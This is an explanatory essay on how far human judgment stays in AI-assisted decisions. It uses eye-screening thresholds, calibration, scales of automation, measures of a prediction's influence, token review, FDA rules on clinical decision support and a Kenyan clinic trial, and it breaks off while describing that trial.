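# Automated and advisory decisions: how much human involvement AI systems keep, and why it matters economically

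## The parts of a decision and the ways to share it with a machine

Software now helps make many routine decisions, such as whether a bank approves a card payment, a court grants bail or a clinic sends a patient to a specialist. In some of these, the software gives an estimate to a person, who decides. In others, the estimate triggers the action and nobody looks at the case. Software can also settle some cases and leave the rest to people. The same predictive model can be used in any of these arrangements, so its quality alone doesn't determine how good the decisions will be, what they will cost or who is responsible for the bad ones.

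### Prediction, judgment and action

Much of the economic vocabulary comes from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, three economists at the University of Toronto. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019) separates prediction from judgment, which people usually do together when they decide. Prediction is using the information one has to generate information one lacks. Judgment is working out how good or bad each action would be in each possible situation. The action follows both.

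Their example is card fraud. Unless a bank is certain whether a payment is honest, it needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with letting a thief through. A better fraud detector doesn't provide that comparison.

In their formal model, prediction has no value without judgment. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action, which always pays S, and a risky one, which pays a higher amount R in some situations and a lower amount r in others. Before anyone has judged which situations are which, the risky action has the same chance v of paying R in each, so its expected payoff is always vR + (1 − v)r. The model assumes that this is no better than S, so the decision-maker chooses the safe action even with a perfect forecast of the situation. The forecast becomes useful only once somebody can work out what the risky action yields in the predicted situation. It also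 saves thinking, since nobody needs to judge situations that won't arise.

AI has lowered the cost of prediction, which can favor either automating a decision or leaving it to a person. According to a companion paper, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a decision can be automated only if someone can specify in advance what to do for every prediction the machine might return. Rio Tinto could do this at its iron-ore mines in the Australian desert, where the roads are private and surprises are few. Once software could predict hazards, the company could run dozens of trucks there without drivers. In brain surgery, by contrast, a pen-like camera from ODS Medical predicts during the operation whether a patch of tissue contains cancer, but the surgeon still chooses how much to cut.

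Sometimes one tool does both. Gmail's Smart Reply proposes three short answers to an email. For an executive assistant who drafts replies for a boss to approve, that is the whole task gone; for a licence clerk who answers the public directly, it is a time-saver, because the clerk still decides what to send. (What this does to jobs and wages overall is a separate and messier matter.)

Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines may handle both common and very rare situations, leaving people the ones in between. Common situations go to machines because people have already learned the right response and can write it down. Very rare situations may go to machines too, because if nobody can predict them or work out a clever response, the best available policy is a fixed default, which a machine can apply.

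The 2019 model's assumption that only humans can exercise judgment now looks dated. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) had already noted that each time a person steps in, the intervention becomes data, and with enough of it a machine can learn to predict what the person would have done. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) treats generative AI as able to supply some judgment itself. The narrower claim that a valuation of the outcomes has to enter the decision somewhere still holds, and is enough here. A person can form that valuation case by case, write it into a rule beforehand, or leave a machine to copy it from past choices.

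### Where a 10% threshold comes from

Suppose an eye clinic screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Software uses a photograph of the eye to estimate the probability p that the patient has disease a specialist should see. The clinic can refer the patient or send them home. An unnecessary referral costs $100 and a missed case costs $900, while the two correct outcomes are counted as zero.

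Referring is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × $100. Sending the patient home is a mistake only if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is p × $900. Referral is the cheaper choice when

900p > 100(1 − p), which is to say 1,000p > 100, or p > 0.10.

At 10%, referring the patient and sending the patient home both cost $90 on average. At 30%, referral costs $70 and sending the patient home costs $270. At 4%, referral costs $96 and sending the patient home costs $36, so the patient should go home.

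Medicine has had this rule for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived such thresholds for treatment and testing. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the treatment threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who isn't. If B is 900 and H is 100, the threshold is one tenth. Only the ratio of B to H matters, so costs of $9,000 and $1,000 would give the same answer.

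So whoever types "10%" into the software is judging a missed disease to be nine times as bad as a wasted referral, even though the number looks like a technical setting. A person's choices can also reveal how they weigh the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating diagnostic tests, gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer but not at a lower risk. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unneeded biopsy.

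Reasonable people can choose very different thresholds for acting on the same prediction. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps to decide between advanced and conservative surgery. The usually recommended threshold for advanced surgery is 10%, but clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour, compared with up to 1.5 at 40%. A woman with a predicted risk of 20% would therefore get a different operation depending on which threshold her hospital had adopted.

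A default cut-off that looks neutral doesn't avoid this. A 50% cut-off treats the two errors as equally bad, and at the eye clinic it would send the 30% patient home. Another common choice is the cut-off that maximises the sum of sensitivity (the share of ill patients the test flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Van Calster and colleagues object that this gives the two equal importance, which is almost never right in medicine. An engineer who tunes the software this way has made the clinic's value judgment for it, possibly without noticing.

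The right threshold also varies between patients. For a patient who lives far away and loses a day's pay, an unnecessary referral might cost $200, and the same arithmetic then gives a threshold of 200/1,100, or about 18%. Djulbegovic and colleagues include such preferences in their formula. Agrawal and colleagues list setting the threshold among the tasks that remain in radiology once a machine can read the scan. Someone must decide what probability justifies a biopsy, and how that should change with age, medical history, or a doctor's sense of what the patient wants.

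### Errors, and what the probability has to mean

Referring a healthy patient is a false positive, and sending an ill patient home is a false negative. Lowering the threshold for referral leads to fewer false negatives but more false positives, and raising it does the reverse, so reducing both requires a better prediction.

The derivation also assumed that the model is calibrated, meaning that among patients given a 10% risk, for example, about 10 in 100 have the disease. Researchers far more often report discrimination, which is a model's ability to rank ill patients above healthy ones. A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models of heart-disease risk that were compared on two million British patients. They ranked people almost equally well (0.771 and 0.776 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and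 1 is perfect), but one overestimated risk. At the same 20% threshold, the calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and the other selected 206.

Suppose the clinic's software doubled every risk. A patient whose true risk was 5% would be scored at 10% and referred. The clinic would then be acting as though a missed disease were 19 times as bad as a wasted referral, even though nobody chose that ratio. An experienced reader might learn that the scores are too high and discount them, but a fixed rule won't, so calibration matters more as people leave the process.

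Calibration also tends to be poor when a model is used somewhere new. *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* tested three models that predict children's return to hospital at 47 other hospitals. One model was adequately calibrated at three of the hospitals, and the other two at nine each. A clinic that buys a model built elsewhere should check the model's probabilities against its own patients' outcomes before basing a decision threshold on them.

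### Four ways to run the clinic

| Arrangement | What happens to each photograph | Where the judgment enters |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | A trained grader reads it and decides | In the grader's head |
| Advisory system | Software estimates the risk; the grader sees the estimate and decides every case | In the grader's head, at least on paper |
| Selective automation | Software decides some cases alone and passes the others to the grader | Partly in cut-offs set beforehand, partly in the grader's head |
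| Full automation | Software refers everyone above 10% and sends everyone else home | Entirely in the cut-off |

The human-alone clinic has a threshold too. It is just unwritten, and probably differs from one grader to the next.

Advisory systems show either a prediction or a recommendation, and the two are easy to confuse. A grader who sees "14%" on the screen still has to weigh the two errors. If the screen shows "refer", somebody has already weighed them, and the grader is reviewing a finished decision.

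In eye screening, the usual design for selective automation lets software clear the negatives and has a person check only the positives. The review *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* calls this semi-automated screening. The grader can strike out false positives but never sees false negatives, which cost nine times as much. The remedy is to lower the software's cut-off, because a false alarm at this stage leads to a few minutes of reading instead of a $100 referral. If a reading costs $10 and the grader makes no mistakes, the software should pass on everyone whose probability of disease is above about 1.1%.

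A clinic could instead set two cut-offs, let software decide the cases at either end, and have a human read those in between. The 1980 threshold paper also uses three zones, one for withholding treatment, one for treating and a middle one for further tests. In the clinic, the human reading serves as the test. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) uses no fixed zones. It estimates how likely the algorithm and the human each are to err on each case, then divides the work accordingly. On retinopathy images, this did better than automating every case or none.

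The boundaries between the four are blurred in practice. Agrawal and colleagues borrow a distinction from organisational economics between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over what happens. A person who watches too many kinds of case judges each of them worse, so in their model it makes sense to stop watching some, including some where the person's input would have improved the decision. The machine then has real authority over those cases, even if the person keeps formal authority. An "advisory" clinic may therefore be automated in effect, and to find out, one has to measure how closely its actions follow the machine's predictions.

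### What the choice trades off

In theory, keeping a human involved can make decisions more or less accurate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat an AI's advice as new evidence even when it partly repeats what they already knew. If people make this mistake, there is always a level of AI capability above which the AI alone is more accurate than the person it assists. When the AI and the person have largely the same information, the AI only needs to be more accurate than the unaided person, but when their information overlaps moderately, it needs to be more accurate by some margin.

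Agrawal and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion in their 2025 paper. Full automation offers consistency, low running costs and scale, but it relies on judgment fixed in advance and can't adapt to unusual cases. Better tools make adaptable humans more productive, which makes automation harder to justify. However, the model applies the improvement only to the human's side of the comparison and holds the automated system's accuracy fixed. If both use the same better predictions, the result is no longer guaranteed. The first model seems the closer fit for a clinic that asks one narrow question of every photograph, while the second suits a physician who has the whole patient to treat.

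Removing more human labour doesn't always lower costs. *Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening* reports annual costs per patient in Singapore's national programme of $77 with human graders, $62 with semi-automated screening and $66 with full automation. The software's specificity had the most effect on the cost difference, presumably because without a grader every false positive goes on to a specialist. A somewhat better model could close the $4 gap between full and semi-automated screening.

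*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason to stop short of full automation. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so a firm often does best to buy a fairly good system and pay people to handle what remains. For computer vision, the paper estimates that a single firm would find it worthwhile to automate about 11% of exposed tasks, measured by the pay that goes to them. That share rises sharply when many users split the development cost, and a national screening programme is much closer to that case than a single clinic.

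Speed favours full automation most where seconds count. A car's prediction of a collision is of little use if the car has to wait for the driver to agree before acting. Eye screening is less urgent. *Two Singapore public healthcare AI applications for national screening programs* describes a programme in which reports used to take two to three weeks and then almost always came back within a day. The programme achieved this by sending the images to a central reading service, before it added AI.

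The degree of human involvement also affects who answers for errors. A driver who gets a blind-spot warning remains responsible for the turn, and American law requires a human judge to rule on bail however good the risk score. At the eye clinic, a grader who sends home a patient whom the software put at 12% is identifiably responsible for that decision. Under full automation with a 10% cut-off, a patient with disease whom the software put at 8% goes home because of a policy. If the software is calibrated, eight in every hundred patients with that score have the disease, and whoever approved the cut-off accepted those misses in advance.

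## How to measure how far a machine's prediction settles the action

### Three meanings of "more AI"

A hospital manager who reports using more AI than last year could mean three things. The model may have become more sophisticated. It may learn more from data, with less of it specified by hand. Or the model's prediction may now do more to determine what happens to the patient. Only the third change affects how much of the decision is left to a person.

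A system can be fully automated without having learned anything from data. A payroll program deducts tax at fixed rates and pays the staff every month, and nobody approves the individual payments, but people wrote every rule it follows. By contrast, a doctor who asks a frontier language model for a second opinion is free to ignore the answer, even though the model learned from more text than anyone could read.

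*Demystifying Big Data and Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Black, 2018) describes a spectrum on which two Harvard informaticists, Andrew Beam and Isaac Kohane, arrange medical tools. It runs from rules of thumb at the simple end to software that detects retinopathy in photographs at the complex end. Tools that use more data and less human guidance are closer to the complex end. The Framingham Risk Score, a calculator for heart disease, is a little further along than rules of thumb, because people guided its design heavily but a statistical model fitted to more than 5,300 patients supplied the rule. Beam and Kohane see no point on the spectrum at which a model suddenly becomes machine learning.

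Their spectrum combines how complex a model is with how little of it people specified. The two usually increase together, but they don't have to. The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022), written for policy makers, describes a complex model of car-engine production that experts specified entirely by hand, setting out how several factories, their machines, shifts and stock affect one another. The Framingham score is simple, even though its rule was learned from data.

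A tool's place on the spectrum also doesn't determine how people use its output. A hospital could let a Framingham score trigger an appointment automatically, while a neural network for retinopathy only shows a grader a percentage. The OECD therefore asks separately what type of model a system uses, how people built the model, and how autonomously the system acts.

### Scales of automation

Engineers were grading autonomy long before machine learning became common. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely steered underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation that have been the standard reference since. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves,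 and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 on, the computer acts without consulting the person first. At level 7 it always informs the person afterwards, at level 8 it does so only if asked, and at level 9 only if its program calls for it. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

A single ladder combines different things into one ranking. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards, which matters for catching mistakes but doesn't change who made the decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens responded in 2000 by rating four stages separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The single ladder has no obvious level for an eye clinic that automates the analysis completely, leaves the choice to a grader and has software book the appointment.

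The OECD has a shorter scale, adapted from aviation, with four levels of "action autonomy". A system with no action autonomy can't act, and a person decides whether to use its output. A system with low autonomy ("human in the loop") acts if a person agrees. One with medium autonomy ("human on the loop") acts unless a person vetoes the action, and one with high autonomy ("human out of the loop") acts without human involvement.

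These scales all measure what a system's design permits people to do, not what they actually do. In a worked example, the OECD rates a credit-scoring system used by bank employees as medium on its scale. The rating would be the same whether the employees vetoed one decision in five or had never vetoed any. A single level also fits selective automation badly, because the same software may decide easy cases without human involvement and only advise on hard ones.

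Economists came later to the idea that automation has degrees. Li and colleagues point out that much early work on the economics of automation treated a task as either automated or not. Their model treats automation as a continuous choice, measured by how much human working time the AI displaces. Working time is the natural unit for studying wages, but it doesn't measure control. For example, a doctor who spends three minutes on every photograph and then always sides with the software has saved no time, but may have had no influence on the decisions.

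### Four things to count

The simplest measure is **the share of cases no person sees**. Calculating it requires only a log of which cases someone looked at individually. If a supervisor approves 400 cases with one click without opening them, all 400 count as unseen.

**The override rate** is the share of reviewed cases in which the person acts against the machine's recommendation. Calculating it requires a record of both the recommendation and the final action. If the machine gave only a prediction, such as "14%", and no recommendation, then whether sending a patient home counts as an override depends on a threshold that perhaps nobody wrote down.

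**The influence of the prediction** is how much the chance of an action changes when the prediction changes and the case stays the same. For a flag that is either up or down,

influence = P(refer, if the flag is up) − P(refer, if the flag is down),

where both probabilities refer to the same patients. Influence is 1 if the flag always settles the matter and 0 if it makes no difference. A log can't supply this number by itself, since each patient in it had only one flag. Someone has to change the flag, or find a situation in which it changed for reasons unrelated to the patient.

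When the prediction is a percentage, its measured influence also depends on which change in the prediction is tested. In a fully automated system with a 10% cut-off, raising a prediction from 8% to 12% changes the action, but raising it from 12% to 30% does not. Someone who tested only the change from 12% to 30% would wrongly conclude that the system had no influence.

**Mutual information** is how much knowing the prediction reduces uncertainty about the action. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a yes-or-no action that happens with probability p is

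H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit for an even chance and zero for a certainty. Mutual information is the entropy of the action minus the average entropy that remains once the prediction is known. It needs a log of predictions and actions, and it copes with outputs that take many values, such as a risk score with a hundred steps feeding into five possible treatments.

This differs from the mutual information between the prediction and the patient's true condition, which in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* is the value of a signal to someone who uses it optimally, when errors are scored by a logarithmic rule. An accurate prediction that nobody reads has plenty of information about the disease but none about the action, while a prediction that has no information about the disease can have plenty about the action if it triggers every referral.

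### Two clinics with the same signature rule

Suppose two eye clinics, North and South, use the same software and require a doctor's signature on every referral. They would get the same rating on all the scales above.

A researcher gives the doctors at each clinic a set of stored photographs, so that no patient's care depends on the answers. The software's flag appears on a random 20% of them. At North, the doctors refer 92% of the flagged photographs and 6% of the unflagged ones. At South, they refer 55% and 25%. Because the flags are random, the flagged and unflagged photographs are alike on average, so the flag must account for the difference in referral rates. Its influence is 0.92 − 0.06 = 0.86 at North and 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30 at South.

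North's doctors refer 0.2 × 92% + 0.8 × 6% = 23.2% of all photographs, which gives an entropy of 0.78 bits. Knowing the flag reduces this to an average of 0.34 bits, so the mutual information is 0.44 bits. The same calculation gives 0.05 bits for South, and full automation with these flags would give 0.72 bits. By this measure, an observer learns almost ten times as much from the flag about what North's doctors will do as about what South's will do, although the flag's influence is only about three times as large in North. Mutual information falls steeply as influence weakens, so values of the two measures aren't directly comparable.

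*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) reverses the calculation to measure the person's contribution. It divides the entropy left in the action once the automation's variables are known by the action's total entropy. If the flag is the only such variable, the human share would be 44% at North and 95% at South. A high share doesn't necessarily reflect judgment, though, because the formula measures only how unpredictable the person's action is given those variables. For example, a doctor who ignored the flag and decided by tossing a coin would score 100%.

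Doctors who keep seeing absurd random flags will soon stop trusting the software, so the experiment has to be short. A clinic can sometimes measure the flag's influence without random flags. If the software flags patients at a predicted risk of 10%, patients scored 9.9% and 10.1% are nearly identical except for the flag, so a jump in referrals between them shows the flag's influence on borderline cases. A clinic can also compare doctors' decisions on the same old photographs before and after a software update changes the flag, if the doctors don't remember the photographs.

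### Agreement without influence

At a third clinic, West, the doctors record their decision before the software shows them anything and can't change it afterwards, so the flag has no influence. Suppose 20% of patients have disease that needs a referral, doctors and software are each right about 95% of ill patients and 95% of healthy ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. They still agree in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases, because they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong.

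| Clinic | Referred, flag up | Referred, flag down | Action differs from flag | Mutual information | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North (random flags) | 92% | 6% | 6.4% | 0.44 bits | 0.86 |
| South (random flags) | 55% | 25% | 29% | 0.05 bits | 0.30 |
| West (real flags, seen too late) | 79% | 6% | 9.5% | 0.35 bits | 0 |

West's doctors refer 79% of flagged patients and 6% of the others. This gap of 0.73 makes West's log look much more like North's than South's, and an auditor could easily mistake it for the software's influence on the doctors. The gap exists because the doctors and the software both detect the disease. Mutual information has the same weakness when the flags are real, because it measures any association, whatever the cause. North's and South's figures reflect influence only because the researcher assigned the flags at random.

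*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) classifies decisions by whether they match the recommendation when the person sees it and when they don't. A decision is "always aligned" if it matches in both cases and "never aligned" if it matches in neither. It is "yielding" if it matches only when the person sees the recommendation, and "contrarian" if it matches only when they don't. All of West's agreement is "always aligned".

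Telling these apart requires what Wang and Baiocchi call silent deployment. The software runs on every case and records its recommendation, but the doctors see it only in some, chosen at random. Suppose they match the recommendation in 80% of cases when it is hidden and 92% when it is visible. If nobody is contrarian, 12% of decisions are yielding. (If some are, 12% is the net figure and more decisions than that have moved.)

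The same data can show whether yielding improved decisions. Suppose the share of correct decisions rises from 84% to 90%. The 6-point gain must come from the 12% of decisions that changed, each of which went either from wrong to right or from right to wrong. So 9% of all decisions were corrected and 3% became wrong, which means three quarters of the changes were improvements.

Silent deployment compares a visible flag with no flag, so it measures something slightly different from influence, which compares a raised flag with a lowered one. If North's doctors would refer 30% of the stored photographs without software, a raised flag adds 62 percentage points and a lowered flag subtracts 24, which together make up the influence of 86 points. A trial that only shows or hides real flags can't show how doctors would respond to a raised flag on a patient the software classifies as healthy. That hardly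 matters for finding out whether a tool helps patients, but it matters a good deal for finding out how doctors would behave if the software went wrong.

### Influence changes with use

How a doctor responds to a tool in the first week may not predict how they respond in the third year. Wang and Baiocchi separate the immediate effect of seeing a recommendation for the first time from the habituation effect, the further change after repeated exposure. They also define a "skilling" effect, which compares how someone who has used the tool performs once it is taken away with how someone who never had it performs. An unaided baseline collected from experienced users may therefore differ from one collected before they started using the tool.

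One of their illustrative models describes growing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The chance that a doctor's t-th decision matches the visible recommendation is

q₀ + β_Z + β_S(1 − ρ^(t−1)),

where q₀ is agreement without the tool, β_Z the immediate rise, β_S the most that habit can add, and ρ sets how slowly the habit forms. Put q₀ at 60%, the immediate rise at 10 points and the habit at up to 20. Agreement starts at 70% and ends near 90%. If ρ is 0.99, it has reached only about 75% by the 28th case.

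Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance, over half of them in medicine, and the median trial had 28 decisions per person. Only 51 trials examined whether the effect changed with exposure or lasted after the tool was withdrawn, and three quarters took place in a laboratory or used written cases.

Longer trials don't necessarily solve the problem. A common design randomizes, for each case, whether the doctor sees the recommendation. If doctors see it half the time, the habit grows only half as strong under the same model. The trial would eventually show agreement rising by 20 points, whereas using the tool on every case would raise it by 30. Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning each doctor to a schedule instead. Some doctors always have the tool, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at staggered times.

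The software's influence can also fall when doctors receive so many useless alerts that they begin to ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue. Or doctors may learn when the software tends to be right and follow it mainly then, so their decisions improve while its average influence may barely change. A clinic that measures influence only at launch won't know which of these has happened since.

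### Formal and real authority

North and South have identical rules about who decides, but at North the software largely determines the result. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, describe this gap between formal and real authority. In their theory, real authority depends on who has the information. A manager may have the right to approve every purchase, but if only the buyer knows the suppliers, the buyer's proposals usually go through. Overload, urgency and lenient rules also help determine how much real authority a subordinate has.

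All three have close counterparts at North. A doctor with 300 photographs to sign off by five o'clock is overloaded and in a hurry, and a rule that accepts a signature without a written reason is lenient. South could use the same software and give its doctors more time.

The analogy has limits. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, giving a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative at the price of some control. Agrawal and colleagues, who carry the idea over to machines, note that software needs no such encouragement: it predicts just as diligently whether or not anyone defers to it. The limit in their model is the person's attention, which is best spent on the kinds of case in which judgment could change the payoff most. (The human reviewer may still need motivating, a problem that Athey, Bryan and Gans have modelled.)

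A clinic's protocol shows who has formal authority. Influence is the best available measure of real authority, but a high figure doesn't prove that the doctors have stopped thinking. A doctor who compared the software with 500 of their own past cases, found it more accurate and decided to follow it would produce the same 0.86 as one who signs without thinking. In both cases the software has real authority over the decision on each photograph, but the doctor who checked knows what they delegated and has some idea when to take that authority back.

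### Signatures, shortlists and vetoes

Token review is human approval that is formally required but almost never changes the outcome. A very low override rate can suggest token review, but it doesn't show how many of the software's mistakes the reviewer missed. Suppose one reviewer at each of two hospitals overrides 2 of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 0.2%, and an independent second reading finds that every override corrected a mistake. If the second reading also finds that the software made 3 mistakes at one hospital and 60 at the other, then one reviewer caught 2 of 3 mistakes and the other caught 2 of 60, despite their identical override rates.

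The useful test is whether the reviewer corrects the software when it is wrong. A hospital can add 50 photographs with deliberately wrong flags to the reviewer's ordinary worklist and remove them before anyone acts on the results. A reviewer who corrects 40 of them is a working safeguard, even if real mistakes are rare. If the reviewer corrects only 3, the review is a token one, whether or not the signature would pass a legal test of human involvement. The test measures the software's influence only where that influence does harm. An average over all cases can hide whether the reviewer catches errors, because doctors may sensibly follow the flag on ambiguous photographs and still reject it when it is clearly wrong.

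Filters are harder to classify. Suppose software ranks 500 job applicants and passes the top 20 to a manager, who hires one. The software rejects 480 applicants, or 96%, without anyone seeing their applications. Among the 20 the manager does see, human control appears strong, because the manager turns down 19 of them. Sheridan and Verplank's scale also places this arrangement near the human end, at level 3.

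The software's influence here depends on which action is measured. Moving an applicant from the rejected pile to the shortlist raises their chance of being considered from 0 to 1, but raises their chance of being hired only from 0 to about 0.05. The second figure would suggest that the software barely matters, even though no rejected applicant can get the job. For a filter, the action to measure is therefore exclusion. This is selective automation, like the screening software that clears healthy patients before a grader looks.

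The manager can exercise some judgment before the filter runs by writing a careful description of the job. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) models people who weigh the effort of telling an AI system what they want against relying on the options it returns. But even with a careful description, the manager can't notice a good applicant whom the filter rejected. Adding a few rejected applicants to the shortlist at random, unmarked, would show how often the manager prefers them.

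The default also matters, because a reviewer may have the power to stop every case but not the time to examine them all. For example, a reviewer might be able to examine 40% of cases before the deadline and reject a tenth of those. If the software needs approval to act, 36% of its recommendations go ahead, 4% are rejected and 60% wait. If the software acts unless the reviewer vetoes, 96% go ahead. The OECD rates the first arrangement as low autonomy and the second as medium, one step higher, although the reviewer has the same formal power to say no in both.

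Under the veto rule, the prediction completely settles the action in the unexamined 60% of cases. The system is again selective automation, but which cases a person sees depends on the reviewer's working hours instead of the difficulty of the cases. The override rate would be 4% of all cases or 10% of examined cases, so a report that gives only one figure should say which it is. Under the approval rule, the same 60% wait in a queue without human review. Whoever wrote the rule chose that delay, which can harm a patient with a bleeding retina.

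## Medical software that advises and medical software that decides

Medicine has used advisory software for decades. Most of it is clinical decision support, which applies rules or a statistical model to a patient's record and shows the clinician a warning or suggestion. Software that gives a result without any clinician reading the case is newer and much rarer. Several of the best-known systems fall between the two, and some are moving from advising to deciding in planned stages.

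### From the patient's record to the clinician's choice

Suppose a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The ordering software checks the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and latest kidney tests, and finds a rule about this combination, which raises the risk of serious bleeding. If the hospital has set that rule to interrupt the doctor, an alert appears on the screen. The doctor can cancel the order, change it or go ahead, usually after choosing a reason from a list. Some alerts are "hard stops" that block the order until a pharmacist or a senior doctor approves it. Minor alerts appear only as a note beside the order.

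Someone has already set a threshold by deciding which drug interactions trigger an alert. An alert takes a few seconds to read and might prevent a haemorrhage, so it seems worth showing even when the danger is remote. A software company also has more to fear from leaving out one alert that mattered than from showing a hundred needless ones. Doctors therefore see so many alerts that they learn to click through them.

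Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Nanji and colleagues reported in 2014 that prescribers in American outpatient clinics had overridden 53% of about 157,000 alerts. They then checked a sample of those overrides and judged 53% (coincidentally the same figure) appropriate. On those numbers, prescribers wrongly dismissed roughly one alert in four.

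Prescribers overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function. The reviewers agreed with 92% of the allergy overrides but only 12% of the kidney ones. Doctors are usually right to dismiss an allergy alert, because many recorded allergies are side effects such as nausea or involve drugs the patient has since taken without trouble. A hospital that used override rates to choose which alerts to switch off would have treated the two kinds as equally useless.

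### What American law leaves unregulated

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support. Two law firms' summaries, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), describe the exemption, which has four criteria:

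1. The software doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software in deciding about an individual patient.

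The ibuprofen alert passes easily because it can name both drugs, describe the danger and cite a guideline, all of which the doctor can check. A neural network that outputs only "high risk" would fail because it gives the doctor no reasons to check. Language models are harder to classify because they can always give reasons, but a plausible reason may not be what produced the recommendation.

Exempt software must be intended to let doctors review its recommendations independently, but the requirement doesn't oblige them to do so. A clinic whose doctors accept nearly every recommendation without reviewing it could still be using exempt software, even though the software effectively makes most of the decisions there.

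FDA issued its current interpretation of the criteria on January 6, 2026, replacing its 2022 guidance. In 2022, FDA held that exempt software should offer a list of options, and that software giving a single specific recommendation was generally a device. Covington reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that FDA was adding conditions that weren't in the statute. FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

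Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much FDA's changes matter. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes the framework as intact, with room for new kinds of output. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider the changes more than minor and find it unusual that FDA made them without asking for public comment. Software that FDA has not examined can now present a clinician with a single recommendation, with the errors already weighed, so more depends on the clinician's ability to check the reasoning.

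FDA still regulates some advisory software. It regulates sepsis alarms because a clinician with minutes to act has no time to review the basis for the alarm. It also regulates any software that analyses an image, so retinopathy software is a device even in a clinic where a grader decides every case. Software for patients or their carers also remains under FDA's existing device policies, according to its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

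### An advisory system in Nairobi

Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe two decision support systems used by Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. The earlier system used decision trees to give reminders for some common conditions, but it handled the variety of patients poorly. Its successor, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to a language model during the visit. The model returns a green signal for no issues, yellow for minor ones or red for critical ones, with written advice.

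The users are mostly clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. One of them, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) about hearing a whoosh in an infant's chest. Njeri credits the tool with prompting a referral that confirmed a heart problem, and says the child "would have just gone home" otherwise.

Penda's first large study covered about 40,000 visits. In Citizen Digital's *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*, the head of Easy Clinic, which supplies the records software, reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 32% fewer omissions in history-taking. But reviewers judged those errors largely from the clinicians' notes, so the study couldn't show whether patients got better sooner.

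Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested AI Consult's effect on patients in a randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to use the same records system without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care and having a missed diagnosis.

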